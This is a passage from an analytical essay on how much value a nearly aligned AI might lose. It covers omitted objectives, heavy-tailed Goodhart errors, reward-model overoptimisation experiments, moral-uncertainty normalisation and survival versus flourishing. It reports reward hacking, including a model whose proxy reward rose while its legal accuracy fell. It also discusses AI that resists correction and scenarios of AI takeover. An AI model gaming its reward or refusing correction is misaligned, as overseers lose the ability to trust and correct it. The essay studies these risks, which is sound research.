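Doubling the budget oddly multiplies the product by 32, so the last column gives the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product), which only doubles. The geometric mean ranks every division in the same order, but underweighting a good reduces it by a much smaller fraction. Both measures are zero if a division leaves out a good entirely. So someone who thinks all five goods are essential can still believe that an AI with badly distorted priorities would do quite well, as long as it gave each good some real share.

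How the AI combines goods matters too. Suppose true value is the product of the goods. An AI that also multiplies them, but gives beauty a sixth of the weight of the others, puts 0.24 of its resources into each of the others and 0.04 into beauty, and loses 59% of the value. An AI that adds them, with a weight of 0.99 for beauty and 1 for each of the others, puts nothing into beauty, because each unit of resources counts for slightly more elsewhere, and loses all of the value. The second AI's main mistake is to treat the goods as interchangeable, which nobody would notice by comparing the two lists of weights.

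### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study omission in general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world to raise a score that depends on only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the robot's score rises with each attribute it includes.
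- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and lowering any attribute frees something for the rest.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot eventually gets as close to its highest possible score as those limits allow.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use what that freed to raise an attribute its objective includes. They point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", for example when only the total amount of good matters.

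Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that the feasible worlds at or above any given level of utility form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, a robot with any incomplete objective, using any method of optimisation, will eventually push utility below any level you name. If the first condition fails, there is at least one incomplete objective that a robot could pursue to the limit while repeatedly returning to a tolerable world.

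We can use the curve *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) from the discussion of bounded theories to see how much depends on the second condition. Suppose there are two goods whose amounts can total at most 2, and true value is *f* of the first amount plus *f* of the second. The best division is 1 of each, worth 1.26. A robot that counts only the first good will reduce the second as far as it can to make room for more of the first.

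| Lowest level of the omitted good | Final amounts | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.86 |
| −3 | 5 and −3 | −18 |
| −10 | 12 and −10 | About −22,000 |

If the omitted good can fall to zero but no lower, the robot still achieves 68% of the best possible value. The loss is enormous only if the good can turn into something actively bad, as some things people value can. For example, a farmer who considers only the cost of meat will crowd animals until they suffer, because that is cheaper than giving them neither pleasure nor pain. It is less clear that variety or beauty can fall far below zero, and the theorem does not guarantee a disaster for goods like these.

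The loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is also fairly mild if we work it out. A website ranks content, and its users and owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the ranking system counts only revenue and engagement, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best. That would be a clear loss for a site that started near the ideal, but a gain for one that started with a total of 10.

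The theorem supports the claim that if an AI's objective ignores something people care about, the AI will sacrifice it whenever that frees resources, and the result can be much worse than if the AI had never existed. But the theorem covers only objectives that leave an attribute out completely. It does not apply to an AI that has learned a distorted version of every human value, which is the kind of near-aligned AI that Katja Grace expects from systems that learn by example.

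### Limited impact and updated objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how relaxing their assumptions helps when returns diminish smoothly. One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any rise in its score is also a rise in true utility. In the earlier example, if the world already spends 0.1 on the fifth good, a robot that never touches that amount and divides the rest as well as possible achieves 80% of the best product.

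They acknowledge that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Even if this works, a robot that acquires a million times as many resources and still holds the fifth good at 0.1 achieves only about a millionth of the best possible product, or 7% of the best geometric mean. Limiting impact protects what people already have, but an AI that settled the galaxies while keeping an omitted value at its present level could fall far short of the best feasible future.

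The other remedy is for the person to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals, they check the state of the world and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This fails against the worst possible robot, which could wreck an omitted attribute for a minuscule gain before anyone reacted, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. But it works if the robot never wastes resources and lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps with the others. The person should then tell it to pursue the attributes where a unit of resources would currently do the most good. For small enough changes, true utility will rise. Resources may then do more good elsewhere, so the person revises the list.

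Combining the two remedies does better still. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone, and the person always asks it to trade off the attribute that matters most at the margin against the one that matters least, the world converges on the best feasible state, even though the robot's objective never contains more than two attributes. An AI can therefore reach an optimum with a very incomplete objective if people correct that objective often enough.

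This result requires that people know what matters most at each moment, that the robot changes the world no faster than they can respond, and that it doesn't interfere with their corrections. An obedient AI might meet the last two conditions, but a near-aligned sovereign never meets the last because it accepts no correction.

### Errors that are rarely large

An AI whose values leave nothing out can still go wrong by misjudging some futures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models an AI's score for each option as the option's true value plus an error. It shows that the outcome of hard optimisation depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With a light tail, such as a bell curve's, very large errors almost never occur. With a heavy tail, the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function,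 so extreme errors do occur.

Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of a million options, where each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. True values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same bell curve, the chosen option has a true value of about 3.4 on average, and error makes up the other half of its score. If instead the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*², the largest error among a million is typically about 1,000, while the best true value is about 5. The AI therefore picks the option with the largest error, and its true value is on average almost exactly 0. With a thousand options, the average true value of the chosen option is about 2.3 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second.

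Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for an AI that chooses at random among all options scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises.

- True value rises without limit if it has no upper bound, the errors are independent of it, and their tail is thinner than any exponential curve.
- True value falls back to the average of all the options if the errors are independent of it and heavy-tailed, and the tail of true value is thinner than that of the errors by a wide enough margin.

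"Independent" here means that how good an option is tells you nothing about how wrongly the AI rates it.

If the best feasible future is worth 1, true value can't exceed 1. Harder selection still moves the choice towards 1 when the errors in the objective follow a bell curve. When the errors are heavy-tailed, harder selection leaves the AI with a typical option, which is acceptable only if most of the options are reasonable, as with a quantiliser.

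The condition about the tail of true value is connected to fussy theories, because Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed. Fat tails make the best futures harder to reach by accident, but they also make a very good future easier to recognise despite the AI's errors. If true value and those errors had identical heavy tails, for example, an extremely high score would be due to real value about half the time.

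The term "catastrophic Goodhart" in the title concerns a particular safeguard. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. They also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often does things that the original would almost never have done. They hope this penalty will stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

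Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if scores are heavy-tailed, because the model can behave normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous score. With the 1/*x*² tail, giving a one-in-a-thousand chance to answers that score above a million raises the average score by at least 1,000 and adds only about 0.02 units of divergence. With a bell curve, giving the same chance to answers that score above 10 adds more than twice as much divergence and raises the average by only about 0.01.

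They then tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They scored random text with two models, the larger of which has 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The distributions looked mostly like bell curves. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best example they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, though they could search only a tiny part of all possible text. They caution that heavy tails are common in the world and that future sources of reward might have them.

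The independence condition may be the weaker point. Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate it, and they give an example in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value, yet hard optimisation achieves little. The AI in the example rates very good and very bad options perfectly but judges mediocre ones erratically, so the highest scores go to mediocre options that it happens to overrate. They say that true value falls back to 0, the average, in the limit. With their numbers it levels off at 1, one standard deviation above the average, but they are right that it stops rising.

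### Experiments on reward models

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which optimisation helps at first and then does harm. A system gives one of three answers. The first two each appear 49% of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its score from the reward model. The reward model scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but ranks the worst answer highest. The table shows what happens if the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

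| Answers generated | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Generating a few answers helps the system avoid the second answer. Generating many makes it almost certain to find the third.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same pattern in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one that scored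 highest.

The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, the gold reward followed the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *α* and *β* are constants for each reward model. Gao and his coauthors fitted this formula to tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula implies that the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and that optimising further would leave the system worse than it was before any optimisation.

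Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence had no measurable benefit beyond stopping the process earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They noted that their curves look very similar to those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and suspected a similar cause, which is that the reward model misses things that matter once answers become unlike those in the training data. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length.

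The falling curve seems to conflict with the finding that reward models have light-tailed scores, because true value should keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, since the features that fool a reward model also make answers worse. If so, a proof that assumes independent errors gives little reassurance about nearly aligned AI.

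Methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, also get worse when developers optimise too far, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey adds that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Another possible remedy is to combine several reward models so that their mistakes cancel out, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models with the same initial training tend to make the same mistakes.

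In the most direct extension, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found how many answers the system should choose from to get the highest gold reward.

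This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were accurate, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest models, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of very slow growth. Aouad and colleagues also proved that no method can beat this rate of growth in a simplified model where the true values of answers follow a bell curve and each comparison carries information only about the two answers compared.

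Increasing the number of comparisons five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of its logarithm by only 40%. In the simplified model, doubling the peak would take roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, or about 8 × 10²¹ starting from 300,000. Additional human judgements about ordinary answers therefore give an AI less and less help in finding extraordinary ones.

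The study tested neither human preferences nor reinforcement learning. The researchers also used the gold model to find each peak, and developers who knew only the smaller model's scores would have to guess when to stop optimising.

Anyone optimising a nearly right objective might have to stop very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal questions in which training raised the proxy reward but reduced accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 questions that the model had not trained on. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers gained legal jargon and citations and became 86 words longer on average. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and there is no reason to expect accuracy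 to fall as quickly elsewhere, but it shows that the early phase when optimisation helps can be short or absent.

### From language models to the whole future

These experiments show that optimising an imperfect objective can first help and then harm, even when the objective agrees well with the true one on ordinary cases. They don't show how much value a nearly aligned superintelligence would lose, because a falling gold reward means that answers are worse than at the peak, and nobody can convert that into a fraction of the best feasible future. The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people, so the experiments leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

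Greater scale could make this problem worse or better. A superintelligence would consider far more than 60,000 options, and stranger ones. But it would probably also understand human values better than a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. The larger of the two language models they tested also overoptimised no more than the smaller. They advised caution in extrapolating these results, because their systems were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and a more capable system might do so.

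The experiments are also a poor guide to the kind of error a superintelligence would have. Someone who compares two answers can notice whether they are clear, polite and correct, and a reward model trained on enough such comparisons will probably give each of these qualities some weight. Its error would then resemble underweighting, which is often survivable. But people can't see from a chatbot's answers whether a digital mind has feelings or what a policy would do to the world in a thousand years, so an AI that learned only from such comparisons might leave these things out altogether. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues could detect such an omission, because the gold model that supplied the labels also did the grading.

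Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address very capable systems more directly. They consider an AI whose objective judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and whose designers fix the objective before the AI learns how the world works. They compare a robot with an untrained brain, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The first is useless but harmless, while the second rearranges the world to suit its objective, which is probably disastrous, so an AI must be competent to do enormous harm.

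They then ask how much information about human values an objective must contain to be safe. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either acceptable or not, and the AI can reach only some outcomes. The designers can't predict which ones, so the objective has to identify a long list of acceptable outcomes, because any single one will probably be out of reach. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, and each has a one in a million chance of being reachable, an objective that leads to an acceptable outcome half the time must contain at least four million bits of information about the designers' values, or about half a megabyte. If the chance of being reachable is one in a billion, it needs about half a gigabyte.

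Those amounts are small by the standards of AI training. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and his coauthors suggest that describing a single acceptable outcome for an AI that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

This conclusion relies on a very strong assumption, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the AI nothing about the value of any other. This is a formal version of the claim that an AI's ratings have no connection with true value outside familiar cases. But real people and AIs generalise. For example, someone who knows that slavery is bad on Earth doesn't need separate evidence to conclude that it would also be bad on Mars.

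Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to an AI that can sort outcomes into groups of equal value but learns nothing about one group from another. They argue that the requirement might hardly shrink, since similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, such as near-identical sequences of events, but much less so for a broad group such as "everyone is healthy and free", because a superintelligence could almost certainly reach some outcome of that kind. The theorem shows that an AI can't be safe if its understanding of value consists of separate facts. Yudkowsky and his critics still disagree mainly about how much of the danger remains for an AI with good general concepts.

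They also prove that, whatever amount of information the designers can supply, some objective within that limit will do better than no optimisation at all, provided the AI doesn't pursue it too hard. This supports the case for mild optimisation, but it guarantees only that a suitable objective and level of effort exist, and designers would still have to find them. Designers of a chatbot can compare its answers with human judgements, see that quality has started to fall and go back to an earlier version. If the system is settling galaxies, they may have no reliable measure of true value, and they may not be able to go back.

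## What follows if catastrophe is all-or-nothing but value is not

Researchers can measure how far a chatbot over-optimizes an imperfect objective by grading it against a better one, but nobody has a better objective for the whole future. Theories of value disagree, sometimes by a factor of thousands, about how much value a nearly aligned AI would lose. Without knowing which theory is right, people still have to decide how much it matters to get an AI's values exactly right.

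### Averaging three theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three utilitarian theories to illustrate the problem. The unbounded theory puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The bounded theory limits both, and the half-bounded theory limits only how good a future can be. In their example, someone thinks the three theories are equally likely to be right.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded | Half-bounded |
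|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious way to combine the theories is to average them. This gives common-sense utopia a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, which makes it as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill put that chance at 54%, which is slightly too high. On this average, an AI that brought about common-sense utopia and went no further would achieve just over half of the possible value, and the future would count as mostly great.

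But each theory's numbers have meaning only within that theory. If we multiplied all the unbounded theory's values by 10,000, it would still rank every gamble in the same order. Averaging across theories is like averaging prices in three currencies, where the answer depends on the exchange rates. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 for every theory is a choice of exchange rate. It assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large under all three theories, and this is one of the things on which they seem to differ most.

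### Other exchange rates

Range normalisation instead assumes that the distance between the worst and best feasible futures is the same on every theory. On the half-bounded theory, nearly all of that distance lies below extinction, so the theory strongly influences choices that risk a terrible future but has almost no influence on choices between good ones. A similar method equalises only the distance between the worst future and extinction.

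Variance normalisation starts with a probability for each possible future and measures how widely each theory's values are spread around their average. It then rescales the theories so that the spreads are equal. The aim is for no theory to have higher stakes than another in general, though any theory may in a particular choice.

Pairwise normalisation relies on direct judgements about two theories at a time. The unbounded and half-bounded theories agree on every choice that involves only bad things. Lowering the half-bounded theory's ceiling towards zero would turn it into negative utilitarianism, which plausibly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad suffering is. So we can give the worst future the same value on both theories. The bounded and half-bounded theories agree on every choice between futures better than extinction, so we can give the best future the same value on those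 two.

Together these judgements put all three theories on one scale. The unbounded theory's values have to be multiplied by 10,000, so the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on that theory and 1 on the others. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on the others. With these invented figures, the theories roughly agree about the value of common-sense utopia but disagree about how much the rest of the universe could add to it. Averaged across the theories, common-sense utopia is worth only about 0.00026 times as much as the best feasible future.

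### Two options and six answers

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. These options could describe two AIs, one that keeps people safe and comfortable near home and a more ambitious one that would probably do something wonderful but might do something terrible.

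In the table, eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia is the worst. Each row is rescaled so that extinction is worth 0 and eutopia is worth 1. Variance normalisation also needs a probability for each future. The assumed probabilities are 10% for eutopia, 40% for common-sense utopia, and either of two values for dystopia, with the remainder going to extinction.

| What the theories agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
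|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best (range) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Variance, if the worst future has a 1% chance | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Variance, if the worst future has a 0.1% chance | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Pairwise judgements | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same under each theory, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, because a 10% chance of dystopia is a loss of 1,000 under the half-bounded theory. With pairwise judgements, the upside-focused option is ten times as good as the safety-focused one. Moorhouse and MacAskill report the same two results. For variance normalisation, they used their own assumptions and found the options close, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

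That near-tie depends on how likely terrible futures are. When they are very unlikely, the half-bounded theory's values have a smaller spread, so rescaling gives that theory more influence, and any option that risks a terrible future looks worse. With the other assumptions in the table, the two options tie when the worst future has a chance of about half a percent. Becoming more optimistic about the future in general could therefore lead someone to switch to building the more cautious AI.

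### The size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that set the scale for comparing theories by the best or worst feasible future, because those futures depend on how much of the universe we can reach. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that we could reach over a billion times more than they had thought. For someone who had set the distance from extinction to the best future equal across theories, this discovery would have cut the value of common-sense utopia on the unbounded theory by the same factor. That theory would then have lost almost all its influence over choices of a familiar size, such as whether to help ten people or a thousand. It seems absurd for a theory on which size matters to become irrelevant because the universe turns out to be large.

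Their own footnotes contain a reply. Before people knew what the universe was like, someone who held the unbounded theory would have wanted it to have the most influence in the worlds where the most value was possible. Ours might not be one of them, since we can imagine worlds with much greater or even infinite opportunities. On that reasoning, the unbounded theory should have very little influence here.

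Variance normalisation avoids the objection only if we keep the probabilities fixed as we learn more about the universe. If we update them to include bigger futures, the unbounded theory's values spread out, and rescaling shrinks them again.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a different problem with the methods that give the unbounded theory more influence. Suppose someone thinks the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as typical uses, but might be a thousand times as good, or a hundred thousand, or ten billion. We could compare these theories by assuming that something ordinary, such as avoiding a stubbed toe, has the same value in each. Much more is then at stake if the more extreme theories are true. If confidence falls tenfold each time the multiple rises a hundredfold, each theory adds ten times as much to the average as the one before. The expected value of the best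 use then grows without limit, and it depends almost entirely on the least plausible theories.

Moorhouse and MacAskill cautiously conclude that a person who is unsure should lean towards the unbounded theory, and therefore towards a fussy view, because on the methods they find most plausible that theory has the most at stake in choices between futures better than extinction. The table supports a weaker version of this. With variance normalisation, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.33, which falls short of mostly great but is thousands of times the 0.0001 it is worth on the unbounded theory alone. A person who is unsure between these theories could think that a near-aligned AI which delivered common-sense utopia had lost about half of the possible value, two-thirds of it, or nearly all of it, and more evidence about AI wouldn't settle which.

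### Survival and quality

A simpler calculation estimates the expected value of the future by roughly multiplying the chance that we avoid a catastrophe by the value of the future if we do. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill calls these factors Surviving and Flourishing. For illustration, he supposes that the chance of surviving this century is 0.8 and that a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average, which gives an expected value of 0.08.

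If we made survival certain and changed nothing else, the expected value would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If we instead made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, it would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times the first, and all three figures match those in the essay. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much expected value as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

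The comparison depends on which number is further from 1.

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

An easygoing theorist would choose something like the last row, where avoiding catastrophe matters more than twice as much as improving what follows. MacAskill's own estimates are close to the second row. The arithmetic therefore shows the consequences of a fussy view of the future but doesn't support that view. The 0.1 also already includes a decision about how to weigh the theories.

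Saving a future is also worth more if the future is good, so achieving both perfect survival and perfect quality would gain 0.92, more than the sum of the separate gains. However, the worlds we save might be unusually bad. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth about 0.019 on average, compared with an average of 0.10 across the two worlds.

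Some critics might think MacAskill and Trammell rigged the comparison by how they defined survival. Under their 0.001 threshold, a near-aligned takeover that leads to a future worth 0.3 counts as survival with lower quality. They admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but they think the line is blurry and that a future without human control could still be worth something.

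Their second reason is a good one. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a human-run future worth 0.1, a 10% chance of a near-aligned sovereign that achieves 0.3, and a 20% chance of a worthless takeover. The expected value is 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.10. Someone who treated every loss of control as a catastrophe worth nothing would get 0.07 and miss 30% of the total. They would also prefer to replace the sovereign with a human-run future, although that would reduce the value from 0.3 to 0.1.

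On the unbounded theory, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, so the threshold would classify locking it in as an existential catastrophe, even though everyone in that society would be wonderfully happy. It would still be a catastrophe with the pairwise average of 0.00026, but with any of the other averages it would be a good or fairly good future. Whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe can therefore depend on the choice of exchange rate.

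### Whether quality can be improved

MacAskill thinks the strongest reply to his argument is that work on quality may achieve less than work on survival. With his figures, raising the quality of the future by one percentage point does 8 times as much good as raising the chance of survival by one. Work on survival therefore does more good if a point of quality is more than 8 times as hard to gain as a point of survival.

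Reducing the risk of catastrophe may be easier than improving the future we get if we survive. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would be willing to pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all, whereas hardly anyone wants to pay for the good use of distant galaxies. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on the rights of digital minds or the settlement of space usually require agreement among many governments. Many of these governance questions will also come up later, when AI systems may be able to handle them better.

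*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* emphasizes the last point. Nobody knows what the world will look like after AI surpasses people, so a treaty on space written now might be worse than one written with a superintelligence's help. But the post also argues that MacAskill understates his case, since by his reasoning the quality of the future could be astronomically more important than survival.

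MacAskill and Trammell reply that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that early research and new organisations made it less so. They guess that, compared with survival, the quality of the future has about 100 times the scale, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times harder to improve. Together these guesses make work on quality 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival, but they claim only that it is at least comparable. Their caution seems right, since any of these guesses could easily be wrong.

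Developers of near-aligned AI could improve the quality of the future by choosing goals that would lead to a fairly good outcome even if the AI escaped control. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill adds that a misaligned AI might have any of a wide range of goals, some much worse than others, and that the character developers try to give it could influence which goals it ends up with.

Averting catastrophe is also not always good for the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists will soon be able to use biological weapons to kill everyone, with a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. In expectation, the future keeps 99% of its value without the government and 95% with it. People who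 cared only about avoiding catastrophe would choose the government, but it would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

### Futures worse than extinction

Multiplying survival by quality assumes that a surviving future has positive value on average. If the average is negative, making survival more likely does harm. Suppose a future devoted to suffering would be ten times as bad as the best future is good. If the average would otherwise be 0.1, a 1% chance of that future would reduce it to about zero. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness, once we allow for moral uncertainty. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that pursuing good futures is the higher priority, because he expects people to create suffering less often than they miss chances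 to create something good, and because it is hard to find ways to prevent suffering.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of *Beyond Existential Risk*, doubts that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living. The commenter argues that beings who would rather be dead could end their lives, so large-scale suffering would occur only if someone created it deliberately, as a threat. This is reassuring about people in a free society, but not about farmed animals, which can't choose to end their lives, or digital minds, whose owners might not let them. An AI that cared for people and ignored every other kind of mind would be nearly aligned by many standards, yet it could oversee a future with vast numbers of such lives.

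The reply also affects how we compare AIs. If an AI's worst mistakes leave the universe empty, the value it achieves can't fall below 0, and a small chance of success makes up for many failures. If its worst mistakes create suffering, an AI that usually gets things right might be worse than one that reliably does nothing.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

We could ignore the quality of surviving futures if they were nearly all excellent. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this kind of claim Dichotomy, meaning that futures cluster near zero or near the best in value, and that nothing we do can move them anywhere else. If Dichotomy and a few modest assumptions were true, reducing the chance of catastrophe would be the only way to make much difference.

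MacAskill and Assadi object that different groups may divide up the galaxies. If those who know the best use of resources control 30% of the galaxies, and value is linear in resources, the future could be worth 30% as much as the best possible one. A 31% share would be slightly better, so no sharp line separates success from failure. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because if we are unsure whether futures cluster in two groups or spread out evenly in value, our overall probability distribution is partly spread out.

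The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who doubted that many future lives would be miserable replies that this works only with a few groups. If a huge number of groups each settled their own region, their successes and failures would average out, and most surviving futures would have similar value. Survival would then be the main thing people could influence. Another commenter finds it more plausible that most permanent mistakes leave the future worth less than 10% of what it could have been. This claim is weaker than Dichotomy but could still guide many decisions. If it is true, almost every near-aligned sovereign would amount to a catastrophe, unless its errors were of the rare kind that lose little value.

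### When one AI is more aligned than another

Even if value is graded, alignment may not be. That depends on how steeply value rises as an AI's values improve. Suppose an AI settles each of 10²² stars, and the value it creates at each one is a product of separate factors. It has the same score on every factor, its mistakes are wasteful but not cruel, and with perfect scores it would create one common-sense utopia around each star. The last column uses the curve on which one such utopia is worth 0.8.

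| Score on every factor | Linear view, 5 factors | Linear view, 100 factors | Low ceiling, 100 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.00000001 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 7 × 10⁻²³ | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 1 |

With five factors and a linear view, alignment is a matter of degree. An AI that scores 0.9 creates more than three times as much value as one that scores 0.7, and every improvement adds value. We can sensibly call the first AI more aligned and mean that its future would be noticeably better.

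With a hundred factors and a linear view, all outcomes can still be ranked from worst to best, but almost all the gain in value comes between scores of 0.9 and 1. An AI that scores 0.9 does a hundred billion times better than one that scores 0.7, but both futures count as existential catastrophes on the 0.001 threshold. The first AI is closer to the target, which may matter to designers who can still improve it, but we can't say it would be much safer to put in charge. So a fussy view can make alignment nearly all-or-nothing in practice, even though it grades outcomes.

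With a low ceiling, the jump happens between 0.55 and 0.65. A very crude approximation of good values is enough, and more alignment beyond that adds nothing. Most of the value arrives once we avoid catastrophe, so we can usefully compare two AIs by the chance that each will cause one. A 1% chance is much better than a 10% chance, so alignment can come in degrees even if catastrophe doesn't. If suffering has to stay below a tiny amount, as it does when a theory counts goods and bads separately, we should instead compare how much suffering each AI would allow, however many good things it created.

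The table gives each AI the same score on every factor, but real AIs' scores would vary. An AI that scores 0.99 on 99 factors and 0 on the last has a higher average than one that scores 0.9 on all 100, but only the first AI's future is worthless. Evaluations that average over many tests can therefore rank AIs in the wrong order, even if every test is accurate. Calling one AI "more aligned" than another is safest as a claim about the value of its future when it scores at least as high on every factor.

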